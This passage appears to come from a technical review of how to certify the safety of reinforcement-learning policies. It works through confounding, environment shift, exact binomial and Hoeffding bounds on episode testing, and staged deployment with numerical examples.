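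Gaps in a dataset's support produce no warning, as the warehouse example shows. The potassium data may have the same problem, since the researchers divided patients into two groups by whether their dose reached a certain amount.

Confounding is harder to notice, because the data can look ideal. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the records don't show it. A drug harms 2% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones. Clinicians can see who is frail and give the drug to 90% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones. The harm rate among treated patients is therefore 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, but a new policy that treats everyone would harm 16%. According to the records, each patient had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so each treated patient's weight is only 2. With enough data, any of these methods would certify that the new policy meets a 10% limit on harm.

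Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions under Unobserved Confounding*, ask how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence decisions to overturn a result. They assume a limit on how far the factor can shift the odds of an action and compute the worst case within that limit. The limit has to come from people who know how the decisions were made. If the factor can act at every step, even a small influence can heavily bias the estimate. The worst-case bounds can still be informative if it affects only one decision in the episode.

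Changes in the environment after data collection affect every certificate about the policy. For example, a delivery robot might have an accident in 1% of episodes on dry days and 10% on wet days. If 5% of the recorded days were wet, the certificate is based on an average rate of 1.45%. In a season when half the days are wet, the actual rate is 5.5%. Missing cost labels are easier to account for than these changes, as long as the fraction missing is known. If the log captures only half the violations, a certified limit of 1% corresponds to an actual limit of 2%.

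### Testing the policy in stages

Testing a policy by running it removes the need for most of these assumptions. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for black-box policies supplied by a vendor. If k of N independent episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper limit on the failure probability at confidence level 1 − δ. With no failures, the limit p solves (1 − p)^N = δ. For 300 episodes and 95% confidence, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. One failure raises the limit to 1.6%. Certifying a limit of 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

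Limits on expected cost are harder to obtain, because rare expensive episodes might be missing from the test. CORE-RL uses Hoeffding's inequality. If an episode can cost up to 200, then 300 episodes with no cost still give an upper limit of 14 on the average. The binomial limit is tighter here. It implies that at most 1% of episodes have any cost, and none can cost more than 200, so the average is at most 2.

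Haroon and Fleming ran each of their policies for 2,000 further episodes and used a bound that accounts for variance. They certified the expected cost for all five trained policies on 10 of the 15 tasks, with 90% confidence per policy. On a task in which a robot drives in circles, the average cost over the five policies was 21, within the budget of 25, but two of them had costs of 59 and 28. No offline statistic they examined would have reliably identified those two. Individual episodes can also exceed the budget when a policy's average cost does not. Pooled over all tasks, the upper limit on the chance that an episode exceeds the budget was 22% for the curated policies, 24% for BC-Safe and 63% for cloning all the data.

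A policy can pass a safety test by doing nothing. On a drone task, the policy trained on curated data had zero cost but earned a reward of only 42, compared with 383 for a policy cloned from all the data. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the policy breaks the cost limit or doesn't complete its task. They also repeat the test with noise in the sensors and actuators to find the conditions under which the certificate holds.

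This kind of certificate is no longer offline, and the early episodes carry the risk that the offline analysis was meant to remove. Deploying the policy in stages can reduce that risk. At first, the policy can propose actions while the old controller acts, which shows how often the two disagree but not what would happen if the policy's actions were taken. The policy can then act under supervision, with every intervention counted as a failure. If the true failure rate is 10% and the operator stops at the first failure, the test lasts ten episodes on average.

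The 300 episodes also have to resemble later use and be independent of one another, so 300 runs on one quiet afternoon would not qualify. The number applies to a single policy. A developer who tests 20 candidates and wants 95% confidence in all the certificates at once needs about 600 failure-free episodes for each candidate.
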